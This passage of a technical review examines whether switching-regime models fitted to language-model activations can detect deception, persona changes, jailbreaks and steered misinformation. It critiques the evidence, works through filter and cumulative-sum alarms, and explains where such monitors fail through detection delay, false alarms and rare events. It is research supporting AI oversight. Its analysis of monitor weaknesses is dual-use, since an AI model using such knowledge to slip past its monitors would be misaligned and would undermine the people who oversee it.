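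The most basic assumption is that the process switches among K rules. If it does not, the model is misspecified, and an analyst can at best recover the switching model closest to the true distribution. Identifiability does not guarantee that this closest model is unique. In clustering, for example, when points spread evenly around a circle are divided into two groups, each as compact as possible, every diameter gives an equally good division, so whether two particular points end up in the same group is arbitrary.

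Harrasse and colleagues call correct specification an idealization and use the switching model only as an approximation of the activations. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues leave robustness to misspecification for future work.

An analyst can still check for arbitrariness by fitting the model to separate sets of conversations and comparing the regimes that the fits assign to new conversations. If the assignments disagree, an alarm based on any one fit is unreliable. Agreement is less informative, because fits to the quarter-turn process would agree every time.

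### Regimes without names

Even if every assumption held, the theorems would not let an analyst tell from unlabeled activations which regimes correspond to a persona or to deception. They identify regimes only up to relabeling, and the likelihood depends only on the activations. With four regimes, for example, there are 14 ways to label some but not all of them deceptive, and the fitted model is the same under each. Deception might also have no regime of its own, because it could share one with fiction writing or spread over several.

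In other fields, researchers can use outside records to name the regimes. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues fitted a two-regime model to monthly data on El Niño and Indian rainfall from 1871 to 2016. One regime covered May to September and the other October to April, so they corresponded to summer and winter. Hulsman and colleagues fitted several models to daily stock returns from the early 2000s to 2022. Their own method found two main regimes, which matched calm and turbulent markets according to a volatility index they had kept out of the fit. They could not easily match the other methods' regimes to market events. With monthly returns, no method gave regimes they could interpret.

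For a language model, the equivalent of the calendar is a set of conversations in which someone has established when the mode changed. Naming four regimes may take far fewer labeled conversations than training a probe on thousands of dimensions. But for deception, even a few reliable labels are hard to get.

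## Whether the regimes found in reasoning traces are real

The identification theorems assume a process that switches, so they cannot show that a language model's activations do. Researchers have looked for evidence of switching mainly in reasoning traces, and they disagree. Carson and Reisizadeh conclude that the activations move among a few discrete regimes, as do Harrasse and colleagues. Gupta and Kumar fitted a similar model but concluded that reasoning is a continuous process whose phases a switching model cannot recover.

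A regime can be real in the weak sense that it helps predict the next activation vector. It is real in a stronger sense if the activations form separate states that a reader could recognize in the text. Most of the positive evidence supports only the weaker claim.

### How the studies differ

Carson and Reisizadeh collected their 40,000 transitions from eight language models of 2 to 70 billion parameters working on mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with versions tuned for reasoning. They used three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. Gupta and Kumar studied only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is also the tuned 8B Llama that Harrasse and colleagues used, so differences between language models cannot explain the whole disagreement.

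| Study | Layer | Projection | Link to stages of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Final | Principal components | Their own interpretation of four clusters |
| Harrasse and colleagues | A middle layer and the last layer | Trained encoder | Labels from a small language model |
| Gupta and Kumar | 16 of 32 | Principal components | Phase labels, scored by mutual information |

### Better prediction

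Carson and Reisizadeh report two held-out R² values for their four-regime model, 0.68 in their main results and 0.74 in a comparison with simpler versions. They do not explain the difference, but the first value may cover the full vector and the second only the 40 projected coordinates. If 0.68 is the right figure, the model improves on a single linear rule, which has an R² of 0.58, by 0.10 instead of 0.16.

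Part of this gain may come from smoothed probabilities, since the appendix uses the same symbol for these as for the regime probabilities in the forecast. The size of this effect depends on how the noise is spread across dimensions. In one dimension, choosing between two offsets after seeing the outcome removes 64 percent of the noise variance. That would add 0.27 to an R² of 0.58, more than the entire gain. In 40 equally noisy dimensions, sorting the outcomes into four groups removes only 3 or 4 percent, which would add less than 0.02. Principal components have unequal variances, so the effect could lie anywhere between these two values.

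Harrasse and colleagues also assign each sentence to its most probable regime given the whole trace. Their gains over a single linear rule are at most 0.116, so even a small leak would matter. To get some indication of how large the leak might be, we can look at a control in which they shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the model. All the gains they list for GSM8K and MATH-500 became negative, as low as −0.437.

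To see why this is informative, suppose that each vector is a single number, +1 or −1, and that shuffling makes the next one a coin toss. There are several ways to forecast it:

- A single linear rule predicts 0 and has an R² of 0.
- A model that assumes the current regime will continue predicts +1 after +1. It is wrong by 2 half the time, which gives an R² of −1.
- A model that looks at the next number to choose the regime predicts it perfectly, with an R² of 1.

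If each regime had been inferred directly from the vector it was used to predict, the gains would have stayed positive after shuffling. A weaker leak is still possible in the original order, where regimes persist and later sentences help identify the current one.

The example also shows that the negative gains come partly from the forecasting method. A switching model reduces to the single linear rule when all its regimes are the same, so a forecast that allowed for uncertainty about the next regime should not do much worse than that rule.

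In another control, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted matrices but shuffled which regime used which matrix. Predictions got worse in every model and dataset, especially in late layers. They take this as evidence of distinct dynamical modes, but lines fitted to pieces of a single smooth curve would pass the same test. Suppose z(t) is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the next value is always its square. One straight line fitted to predict the next value has an R² of 0, while two lines, one on each side of zero, reach 0.94. Swapping the two lines lowers the R² to about −14, even though the process follows one smooth rule.

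### Transfer between models and tasks

If the regimes reflected something general about reasoning, one might expect a fit from one language model to work on another. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their model to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, where it reached an R² of 0.73. The same fit reached 0.65 for Llama-2-70B on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step everyday reasoning questions. It reached 0.48 for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 0.37 for Mistral-7B on StrategyQA. Their other tests across model families gave values between 0.28 and 0.45.

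Poor transfer across model families does not show that the regimes differ, because the models' coordinates have no common meaning. Llama-2-70B has vectors of 8,192 entries and Mistral-7B has vectors of 4,096, so the directions found in one do not exist in the other. Even if each model has its own 40 principal components, the third in one need not correspond to the third in the other. Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they matched the components. A detector will probably need to be fitted separately to each language model.

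The same issue could affect their four clusters. If a single fit combined vectors from several language models, some of the clusters might simply reflect which model each vector came from.

Harrasse and colleagues tested transfer between datasets. They trained the encoder on GSM8K only, then fitted a four-regime switching model to each dataset. After matching the regime labels, they scored the similarity of two transition matrices T₁ and T₂ as

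S = 1 − ‖T₁ − T₂‖ / √(2K)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro all scored at least 0.85 against each other. This sounds high, but very different matrices can reach it. Suppose every regime has a persistence of 0.8. In one matrix, the regimes follow each other in a circle, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. In the other, regimes 1 and 2 alternate, as do 3 and 4, and the chain never crosses between the pairs. The score is still 0.86, because most of the probability in both matrices is on staying put. The positions of the regimes in the shared embedding also matched fairly well, with cosine similarities of at least 0.76, which is somewhat better evidence.

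### What tuning for reasoning changes

The most consistent result that Harrasse and colleagues report is that tuning makes the transitions "more differentiated". They measure this by the total variation distance between each row of the transition matrix and a row in which every regime is equally likely. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a regime has persistence p and moves to each of the other regimes with equal probability, the distance is

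p − 1/K

This formula reproduces their results almost exactly when K is the effective number of regimes.

| Language model | Persistence | Effective regimes | p − 1/K | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0.82 | 4.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 0.78 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5B, tuned | 0.79 | 5.30 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
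| Qwen 14B, base | 0.78 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 14B, tuned | 0.77 | 5.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B, base | 0.74 | 5.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ 32B, tuned | 0.79 | 5.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

So the distance adds almost no information beyond the persistence and the number of regimes. Persistence rises by 0.12 in the Llama pair and 0.05 in the 32B pair, but hardly changes in the two smaller Qwen pairs, where the distance is greater because BIC selected more regimes. BIC tends to select more regimes when it has more data, and models tuned for reasoning usually write longer traces.

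A second comparison avoids this problem by using five regimes for every model and only GSM8K problems that both versions of a model solved. The average stay in a regime rose from 2.18 to 4.73 sentences in the 1.5B pair and from 2.86 to 8.65 in the 14B pair. The difference therefore does not come from the number of regimes or from a higher share of correct answers.

The increase in persistence could still come from trace length. If the five regimes only divide a steady drift into segments, a trace three times as long will stay in each regime three times as long. The controls Harrasse and colleagues describe do not cover trace length or position. The researchers also tuned the base Llama themselves on 100,000 reasoning traces, and persistence fell during training. They suggest that longer or more extensive training may be needed to produce the increase.

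### Where the persistence comes from

To check whether the encoder creates the long stays, Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on randomly chosen pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, persistence fell only slightly in the tuned models, from 0.81 to 0.79, and more in the base models, from 0.66 to 0.58. This is good evidence that neither training on neighboring sentences nor the prior on the transition probabilities created the long stays in the tuned models.

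Shuffling the sentences had a much larger effect. In the tuned 14B model on GSM8K, the average stay in a regime fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. Order clearly matters, but the result does not distinguish regimes from a steady drift, because shuffling destroys both.

If five equally common regimes appeared in random order, the average stay would be 1.25 sentences. Stays of three sentences after shuffling suggest that many traces consist mostly of one or two regimes, as they might if the regimes partly reflected the topic of the problem. For the base Llama on MATH-500, the average stay was 3.91 sentences in the original order and 3.71 after shuffling, so almost all of the apparent persistence could come from differences between traces.

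### Whether a Markov chain describes the switches

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the next regime depends only on the current one. For a first-order Markov chain, the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation gives the probabilities of moving from each regime to each other regime in two steps as T², the transition matrix multiplied by itself. They compared T² with the observed two-step frequencies T⁽²⁾, using the residual

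‖T² − T⁽²⁾‖ / ‖T⁽²⁾‖

They did the same for shuffled sequences of regimes. The tuned models' sequences mostly had smaller residuals than the shuffled ones, while the results for base models were more scattered.

A sequence can pass this comparison easily without being close to a first-order chain. Suppose two regimes alternate exactly every five sentences. The probability of switching is zero after each of the first four sentences and one after the fifth, whereas in a first-order chain it would be the same after every sentence. The fitted persistence is 0.8, so T² gives a 68 percent chance of being in the same regime two steps later. The actual figure is 60 percent, which gives a residual of 0.16. Shuffling the sequence lowers the actual figure to 50 percent and raises the residual against the same T² to 0.36, so the original sequence passes. Refitting T to the shuffled sequence would not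 fix the test, because a random sequence is a first-order chain. Its residual would approach zero, and no real sequence could do better.

The other test compared first-order and second-order chains by BIC, and the first-order chain usually scored better for tuned models. With five regimes, a second-order chain has 80 extra parameters, so it must fit the data substantially better to overcome BIC's penalty for them.

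Labeled text gives some reason to doubt the first-order assumption. In *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations*, Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) had language models divide traces into sustained activities, such as derivation and verification. In 5,142 fully labeled traces, the chance of changing activity depended on how long the current one had lasted. On one benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, it rose from 7.6 percent after one segment to 13.5 percent after 9 to 16 segments. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it fell from 54.3 to 7.2 percent.

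Some of that fall may come from mixing short and long kinds of activity, since the short ones end early and those still running after nine segments are mostly the long ones. But if regimes do correspond to such activities, a hidden semi-Markov model, which gives each regime its own distribution of durations, may suit them better.

### Whether regimes match stages of reasoning

Gupta and Kumar tested whether the fitted regimes correspond to labeled phases of reasoning by computing the normalized mutual information between them. This measure is 0 when knowing the regime provides no information about the phase and 1 when each determines the other. It was at most 0.005 in all three experimental conditions. With two equally common phases and two regimes, a value of 0.005 would mean that guessing the phase from the regime is right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

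They found that the regimes were instead associated with position in the trace (χ² = 2,343) and the type of token (χ² = 293). Both associations are highly significant, but χ² grows with the amount of data, so even a weak association can produce a large value. For weak associations, the mutual information is roughly χ²/(2N), where N is the number of steps. If their 997 traces averaged 30 steps, N would be about 30,000. If the four regimes were also equally common, dividing by log 4 would give a normalized mutual information of about 0.028 for position and 0.004 for token type. On those assumptions, position would explain only a little of the regimes and token type no more than the phases might, leaving the regimes mostly unexplained.

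Harrasse and colleagues report a much closer match. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct label each sentence in GSM8K traces by stage. In the 1.5B model, a single regime contained 78 percent of the sentences about managing uncertainty and 68 percent of those that checked earlier work. These percentages are strong evidence of a match only if the regime covers a much smaller share of all sentences. Another regime mostly contained final answers, but a regime that tracked only position could also isolate them, since they come at the end of a trace.

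The activations contain information about reasoning stages. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label passages of reasoning traces as one of eight kinds of operation, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion or doing arithmetic. They trained probes on some of the passages and tested them on others. For Qwen3-8B, the probes' average AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier that used only the words and 0.718 for one that used only position. Among passages from similar positions, the probes' AUCs were still at least 0.916. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

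This narrows the possible reasons for the weak match that Gupta and Kumar found. Jeong and colleagues separated the operations best in the middle layers, so layer 16 of 32 should be a reasonable choice. Using principal components need not obscure the operations either. With 128 components and no training beyond averaging the vectors for each operation, the AUC for Qwen3-8B was 0.938. A more likely explanation is that a probe is trained to distinguish the labeled stages, while a switching model is trained to predict the next vector.

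The two switching studies could therefore both be right about their own regimes, since one uses a trained encoder and the other does not. Scoring the regimes from both methods against the same labels on the same traces would test this directly, and it is feasible because both studies cover the tuned Llama on problems from the MATH benchmark. Until someone does this, the claim that regimes correspond to stages of reasoning is weak. But the negative result does not show that reasoning is continuous, because there could be discrete states that match neither the labels nor the fitted regimes.

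### Interventions and pruning

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to change a base model's reasoning by steering it with the dynamics of its tuned version. They chose problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Every 20 tokens, they matched the base model's activation to the nearest of the tuned model's regimes, found the most likely next regime, and pushed the activation toward the value this regime predicted. The base model then solved between 22 and 60 percent of the problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

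The baseline in this comparison is zero only because the test used problems the model had already failed eight times. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 66 percent of the time. Eight new attempts without any push would then include at least one success 34 percent of the time, which is a higher rate than four of the six reported results. A fair test would need new attempts without pushes and others with random pushes of the same size.

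It is also unclear whether the method transplants a pattern of switching. When a regime's persistence is above one half, the most likely next regime is the current one. At the persistence reported for the tuned models, most pushes would therefore reinforce the current regime's rule rather than move the model to another regime.

The strongest practical result comes from PrefixGuard, which the same researchers built to abandon unpromising traces early. It generates four partial traces, up to a quarter of the token budget, and continues the one with the highest score. It then generates further traces and selects a final answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common. The exception was Qwen 14B on MMLU-Pro, where it was 2.1 percentage points less accurate. Its average gain over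 all 12 was 4.5 points.

This suggests that the fitted model can help predict which traces will fail. But the score combines several measures, including a measure of quality from the encoder and the share of time spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. The researchers found those associations using traces they had already labeled correct or incorrect. A linear probe trained on the same labels might do as well, so the result does not show that the regimes were necessary.

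### Discrete states and graded beliefs

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a case where discrete states do not produce separate groups of activations. The disagreement over whether reasoning is discrete or continuous assumes that they would. The researchers gave six open-weight language models long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The source of each sequence was in one discrete hidden state at every step, but the language models received only the letters.

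Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Balcells and colleagues call these probabilities the belief state, and they are the same as the filtered probabilities of a switching model. Linear probes recovered the belief state from the activations with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, while probes trained on randomly reordered beliefs failed. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with one from another sequence, the language model's predictions shifted toward those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift.

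A small example with invented numbers shows what such activations would look like as input to a switching model. Suppose the source has two states and stays in the same state from one letter to the next with probability 0.9. State A produces the letter F 80 percent of the time and Q otherwise, while state B does the reverse. The probability that the source will be in state A for the next letter starts at 0.50, then becomes 0.74 after an F, 0.84 after a second F, and 0.55 after a Q. This probability changes gradually, even though the source is always in exactly one state.

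Each letter also has its own update rule. An F usually raises the probability and a Q usually lowers it, whichever state the source is in. A switching model would therefore fit this reading best with one regime for F and another for Q. Its regimes would match the tokens, while the information about the hidden state would be in the level of the reading. A similar effect may contribute to the link with token type that Gupta and Kumar found.

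If a language model represented its persona in this way, a probe for the belief could detect a change of persona better than the fitted regimes. This is speculative, because the experiments used artificial sequences that the language models could predict well. Some of the high R² values also have a simpler explanation, which is that a probe can easily read a few numbers from thousands of activations. In one control, sequences with little or no memory still gave surprisingly high values for this reason.

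Clustering alone cannot show whether the activations fall into discrete states. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues) groups reasoning steps into latent states, but a clustering algorithm returns groups even from evenly spread data. A better test is to compare the switching model with a smooth model of similar flexibility, such as a small neural network that predicts the next activation vector. Another is to simulate traces from the smooth model and fit regimes to them. If those regimes last as long and predict as well as the ones from real traces, there is no need to suppose that the language model switches.

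### Controls for a claimed regime

- **Forecasts:** Predict held-out conversations using only past and present vectors, and compare the results with a smooth nonlinear model as well as a single linear rule.
- **Simulated data:** Run the whole procedure on traces simulated from the smooth model.
- **Position and length:** Check that the regimes still match the labels among sentences at similar positions, in traces of similar length.
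- **Wording:** Compare the regimes with a classifier that sees only the text, and test them on passages that use similar words in different stages.
- **Order:** Shuffle the sentences within each trace, and report how much persistence remains.
- **Stability:** Refit the model to separate sets of conversations, and check that the fits divide new conversations in the same way.
- **Labels:** Measure the match with labels made without access to the activations, and report the same measure for position and token type.

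## Raising an alarm while the model is writing

A live monitor has to decide at every step whether to interrupt, before the language model has finished writing. It therefore can't use smoothed probabilities, which Kole (2010) calculates in *Markov Switching Models* by working backward from the last observation.

### The filter

At each step, the filter makes a forecast and then corrects it. Let p_i(t−1) be the filtered probability of regime i at the previous step, and let f_j(t) be the density of the newest vector under regime j.

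q_j(t) = Σ_i p_i(t−1) T_ij

p_j(t) = q_j(t) f_j(t) / Σ_k q_k(t) f_k(t)

This is the forward pass of EM with the parameters held fixed. Each update uses only the previous probabilities and the new vectors, so the amount of computation per update does not grow with the length of the conversation.

Suppose regime 1 is ordinary and regime 2 is harmful. Their predictions for the next reading differ by two standard deviations, each regime has a 0.05 chance of switching to the other at every step, and the probability of regime 2 starts at 0.01. A reading at regime 2's mean is e², or 7.4, times as likely under regime 2 as under regime 1. The forecast first raises the probability of regime 2 from 0.01 to 0.059, because a switch may just have happened. The reading then raises it to 0.32, and two more such readings raise it to 0.79 and then 0.96.

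| Reading | Filtered probability of regime 2 | Smoothed probability after the third reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Measuring detection delay from the smoothed column would show almost none, because that column places the switch at the first reading by using later readings that a live monitor would not have yet.

One compromise is to wait briefly before estimating which regime was active at a given step. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) describes recession probabilities that use one further quarter of data and reports that they track the official dates very well. In the example, one more reading raises the probability that regime 2 was active at the first reading from 0.32 to 0.71. By then the filtered probability for the current step is 0.79, so waiting helps to date a switch but not to detect it sooner.

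The filter can also forecast further ahead by applying the transition probabilities repeatedly. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a similar method for AI agents. The method fits a Markov chain to records of past runs and sends an alert when the probability of staying safe falls too low. When the transition probabilities are fixed, such forecasts give little advance warning, as in the test with bouncing-ball videos.

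### The threshold

The simplest alarm goes off when the probability of regime 2 passes a threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold can be calculated from how bad it is to miss a harmful switch compared with interrupting needlessly. If a miss is nine times as bad, for example, the monitor should interrupt when the probability is above 0.1.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In the example, the alarm goes off at the first reading with a threshold of 0.3 and at the third with a threshold of 0.95. But in regime 1, a reading as high as regime 2's mean occurs by chance about once in 44 steps, so a threshold of 0.3 would cause false alarms roughly that often.

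### Page's cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does not require switching probabilities. It adds up the evidence for regime 2 and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + log[ f₂(t) / f₁(t) ] )

The alarm goes off when S(t) reaches a threshold h. In regime 1 the log ratio is negative on average, so S(t) stays near zero. After a switch the log ratio is positive on average, so S(t) climbs.

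*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard results. The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h, and the delay is about h/D when the threshold h is high. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio while regime 2 is active. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, D = d²/2.

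In the example, D is 2. A threshold of log 10,000, or about 9.2, gives a mean time to false alarm of at least 10,000 steps and a delay of about five steps. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only 2.3 steps to the delay. How far apart the regimes are matters much more. With the original threshold, the delay is about 18 steps if their predictions differ by one standard deviation and 74 if they differ by half a standard deviation.

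Xu and colleagues used the test to detect when a reasoning model had settled on an answer. They repeatedly prompted the model for an interim answer, measured its uncertainty about that answer, and stopped the reasoning when the sum crossed the threshold. This cut token use by about a tenth and lowered average accuracy from 64.3 to 63.1 percent across three models and three benchmarks. The task suits the test because the uncertainty drops sharply and a false alarm risks only a wrong answer.

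### What the guarantee assumes

The bound on false alarms assumes that the analyst knows both distributions and that steps are independent given the regime. A switching autoregression relaxes the second assumption. Its densities take the previous vector into account, so only the noise has to be independent.

Dependence can change the false-alarm rate of tests of this type, though Xu and colleagues argue that it does little harm because the tests still detect a shift. In the monitor from *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), scores at successive tokens had a correlation of 0.94. Raising the threshold by 1 would have multiplied the time between false alarms by about 2.6 if the scores had been independent, but the measured factor was about 1.05.

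The ordinary distribution is also hard to estimate because conversations differ from one another. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a similar problem in monitoring training runs. In all three tests, alarms went off on a healthy run, even with thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations, because healthy runs differed from each other by more than the noise within each run. For conversations, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) found that thresholds set on synthetic harmless dialogues did not transfer to real ones.

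An analyst could instead take the baseline from the opening of the same conversation, but this works only if the opening is ordinary. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three language models 100-turn tasks, such as keeping track of a budget. Their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about twenty turns, before any detector had a usable baseline. CUSUM and four other detectors, applied to measures of the replies such as coherence and consistency, gave no reliable early warning. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change-point alarms for deployed models, including for shifts in refusal behavior, but notes that behavior may keep changing after the switch, so the harmful distribution may not be stable either.

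### Setting the threshold from data

With enough labeled conversations, an analyst can set the threshold without knowing either distribution. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, take n safe conversations and find the share R that would trigger an alarm at any step. They then choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

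The chance of a false alarm in a new safe conversation is then at most ε, averaged over possible calibration sets, as long as new conversations resemble the old ones. This bound holds for any score, including a filtered probability.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this single threshold with sequential tests that learn how scores behave at each step. The threshold raised alarms earlier on both mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. On multi-turn attacks scored by an existing safety classifier, one of the sequential tests caught the most harmful conversations, but every method caught fewer than 80 percent. On a different dataset, with a classifier trained to detect harm token by token, the share caught was close to 100 percent. The quality of the score therefore mattered more than the rule for turning it into an alarm. A switching model has to outperform a baseline of a calibrated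 threshold on a good probe.

### Rare switches

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful switch, and a monitor detects 90 percent of these and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other conversations. In a million conversations, 100 contain a switch, and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also raises false alarms in 9,999 ordinary conversations, so only about 0.9 percent of its alarms are correct.

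For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent. Under Schirmer and colleagues' rule, setting a threshold for that rate takes at least 11,000 ordinary conversations, and if only that many are used, none may trigger an alarm. Confirming the rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 33,000 ordinary conversations without an alarm, based on Şenol's formula for the upper bound on the false-alarm rate after n such conversations, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

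A filter can account for the rarity of harmful switches through its switching probabilities, but it then takes longer to detect a switch. If each conversation lasts 50 steps, the chance of a harmful switch is about two in a million per step. With that figure in the earlier example, and the same 0.05 chance of switching back, the filter needs seven readings at regime 2's mean, instead of two, before its probability of regime 2 passes one half.

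An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if it triggers a second check. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 45 percent of the conversations that both flagged would contain a switch, and both monitors would flag the same 81 percent of switches. But two monitors that read the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

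### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply Page's test to activations from multi-turn conversations. They want to catch jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give harmful answers that it is trained to refuse. Before each reply, the system does the following:

1. It reads layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and reduces the 3,584-entry vector to 69 numbers, five of which are projections onto directions related to refusal.
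2. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The system converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds for benign conversations, and adds the result to a cumulative sum that resets at zero.
4. If the sum reaches a threshold, the alarm goes off. If the sum is only approaching the threshold, a small transformer simulates eight attacking and eight benign continuations, each three turns long. The alarm also goes off if the attacking ones end with much higher sums.

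Yan and colleagues measured the lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful.

| Benchmark | Average lead in turns | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 | 89.7% | 8.0% |

The best of the eight alternatives on this measure involved retraining the language model. It had leads of 0.31 to 0.55 turns and a lower false positive rate, between 4.2 and 5.9 percent.

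Page's test reduced false positives, but it also delayed the alarms and lowered the share of attacks caught. Without it, the lead on XGuard-Train rose to 1.49 turns, the share of attacks caught to 93.8 percent, and false positives to 13.8 percent. The simulated continuations offset part of the delay, and without them the lead fell to 0.53 turns.

The order of the turns also seemed to matter. Shuffling them lowered the AUC from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that scored each turn separately reached only 0.517, close to chance. But when Yan and colleagues removed the transformer, which they say reduces the system to judging single turns, the system still caught 83 percent of attacks with 9.8 percent false positives. That is hard to reconcile with the near-chance AUC of the network that scored turns separately.

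Subtracting the benign average could cause false alarms in long conversations. It makes the steps average zero in benign conversations, but Page's test needs that average to be negative. A sum with no downward drift will eventually reach any threshold. In the earlier example, centering the log ratio this way would cut the mean time to false alarm from at least 10,000 steps to a few dozen. XGuard-Train conversations average only about five turns, so the reported rates would barely reflect this problem.

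The test also compares attacks with benign conversations that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. It does not compare successful attacks with ones that the model resisted, so a detector could do well by recognizing hostile users without detecting any change in the language model. If one conversation in 10,000 were a successful attack, about one alarm in 900 would be correct at the XGuard-Train error rates.

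Other tests of conversation monitors have had mixed results. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a cumulative-sum monitor that caught only 12.1 percent of successful attacks, with a 15.1 percent false-positive rate. A text-only system in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) anticipated 88.3 percent of safety violations. Any monitor that reads activations should therefore also have to outperform one that reads only the transcript.

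### How much accumulating evidence helps

Itkin measured how much a better score and adding up scores over time each improve detection. The task was to detect the start of hallucinated passages in 2,700 generated texts, using 33 features of each token drawn from the text and the token probabilities. Itkin modeled the labels as a two-state Markov chain, in which a hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average. All the detectors below had thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens.

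| Detector | Mean delay in tokens, when it caught the start |
|---|---|
| CUSUM with fitted Gaussians | about 41 |
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 |
| The same nonlinear classifier with CUSUM | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 |

Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and accumulating its scores saved another 4.5. If activations behave similarly, an analyst may gain more from improving a probe than from modeling the sequence. The poor result for fitted Gaussians is also a reason for caution about the switching models that researchers have fitted to activations, because those models assume Gaussian noise. However, Itkin's Gaussians ignored correlations between features, which a full covariance matrix would capture.

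All of these delays are far above the theoretical minimum of about 1.3 tokens, and they exclude missed hallucinations. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught only 24 percent. The allowance for false alarms was also generous, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1 percent of texts would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

### Regimes that the fit never saw

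Filtered probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot show that none of the regimes fits. Suppose regimes 1 and 2 in the earlier example have means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the reading is −4. Regime 1 would produce a reading that far from its mean only about once in 16,000 steps, yet the filter gives regime 1 a probability above 0.999 because regime 2 fits even worse.

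The problem does show up in the denominator of the filter's update, Σ_k q_k(t) f_k(t). This is the density that the model assigned to the new vector given the earlier vectors, and Hamilton uses it to calculate the likelihood when fitting the model. A monitor can raise a separate alarm when this density is unusually low, with almost no extra computation.

This alarm is weak in high dimensions because it adds up the noise from every direction. With 40 dimensions and Gaussian noise, the squared prediction error, scaled by the noise covariance, averages 40 under the correct regime and exceeds 73.4 once in 1,000 steps. A new mode that shifts the vectors by three standard deviations in one direction raises the average only to 49, so the alarm, set at 73.4, would catch it on about 2 percent of steps. A probe along that direction with the same false-alarm rate would catch it on 46 percent. Itkin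 found a smaller disadvantage for a test of shifts in any direction of the recurrent network's 64-dimensional state, which took 18.1 tokens, compared with 11.5 for the trained score.

A low density also means only that the text is unfamiliar, which could be due to a new language or an unusual format. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that instead compares activations with those from safe behavior on the same kind of prompt, which makes false alarms less likely in emotional but appropriate conversations. The monitor uses activations that the language model already computes, and it increased response time on Qwen3-8B by 2.34 percent.

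## A test on induced false beliefs

Carson and Reisizadeh ran the closest published test of a switching model on a harmful change. They steered two language models toward misinformation and tried to predict whether the models would accept it. The predictions were right for about 88 percent of trajectories from Llama-2-70B and 85 percent from Gemma-7B-IT. However, a detector that recognized only the misleading prompts, or only the topic, might have done as well.

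### The experiment

The misinformation covered twelve themes, including public health, financial myths, fears about AI and historical revisionism. For each theme, Carson and Reisizadeh generated pairs of reasoning texts, each about 50 sentences long. The model wrote the clean text in response to neutral questions, such as a request to summarize the arguments for and against vaccination. For the poisoned text, adversarial prompts at set steps steered the model toward a false claim. There were about 3,000 trajectories in total.

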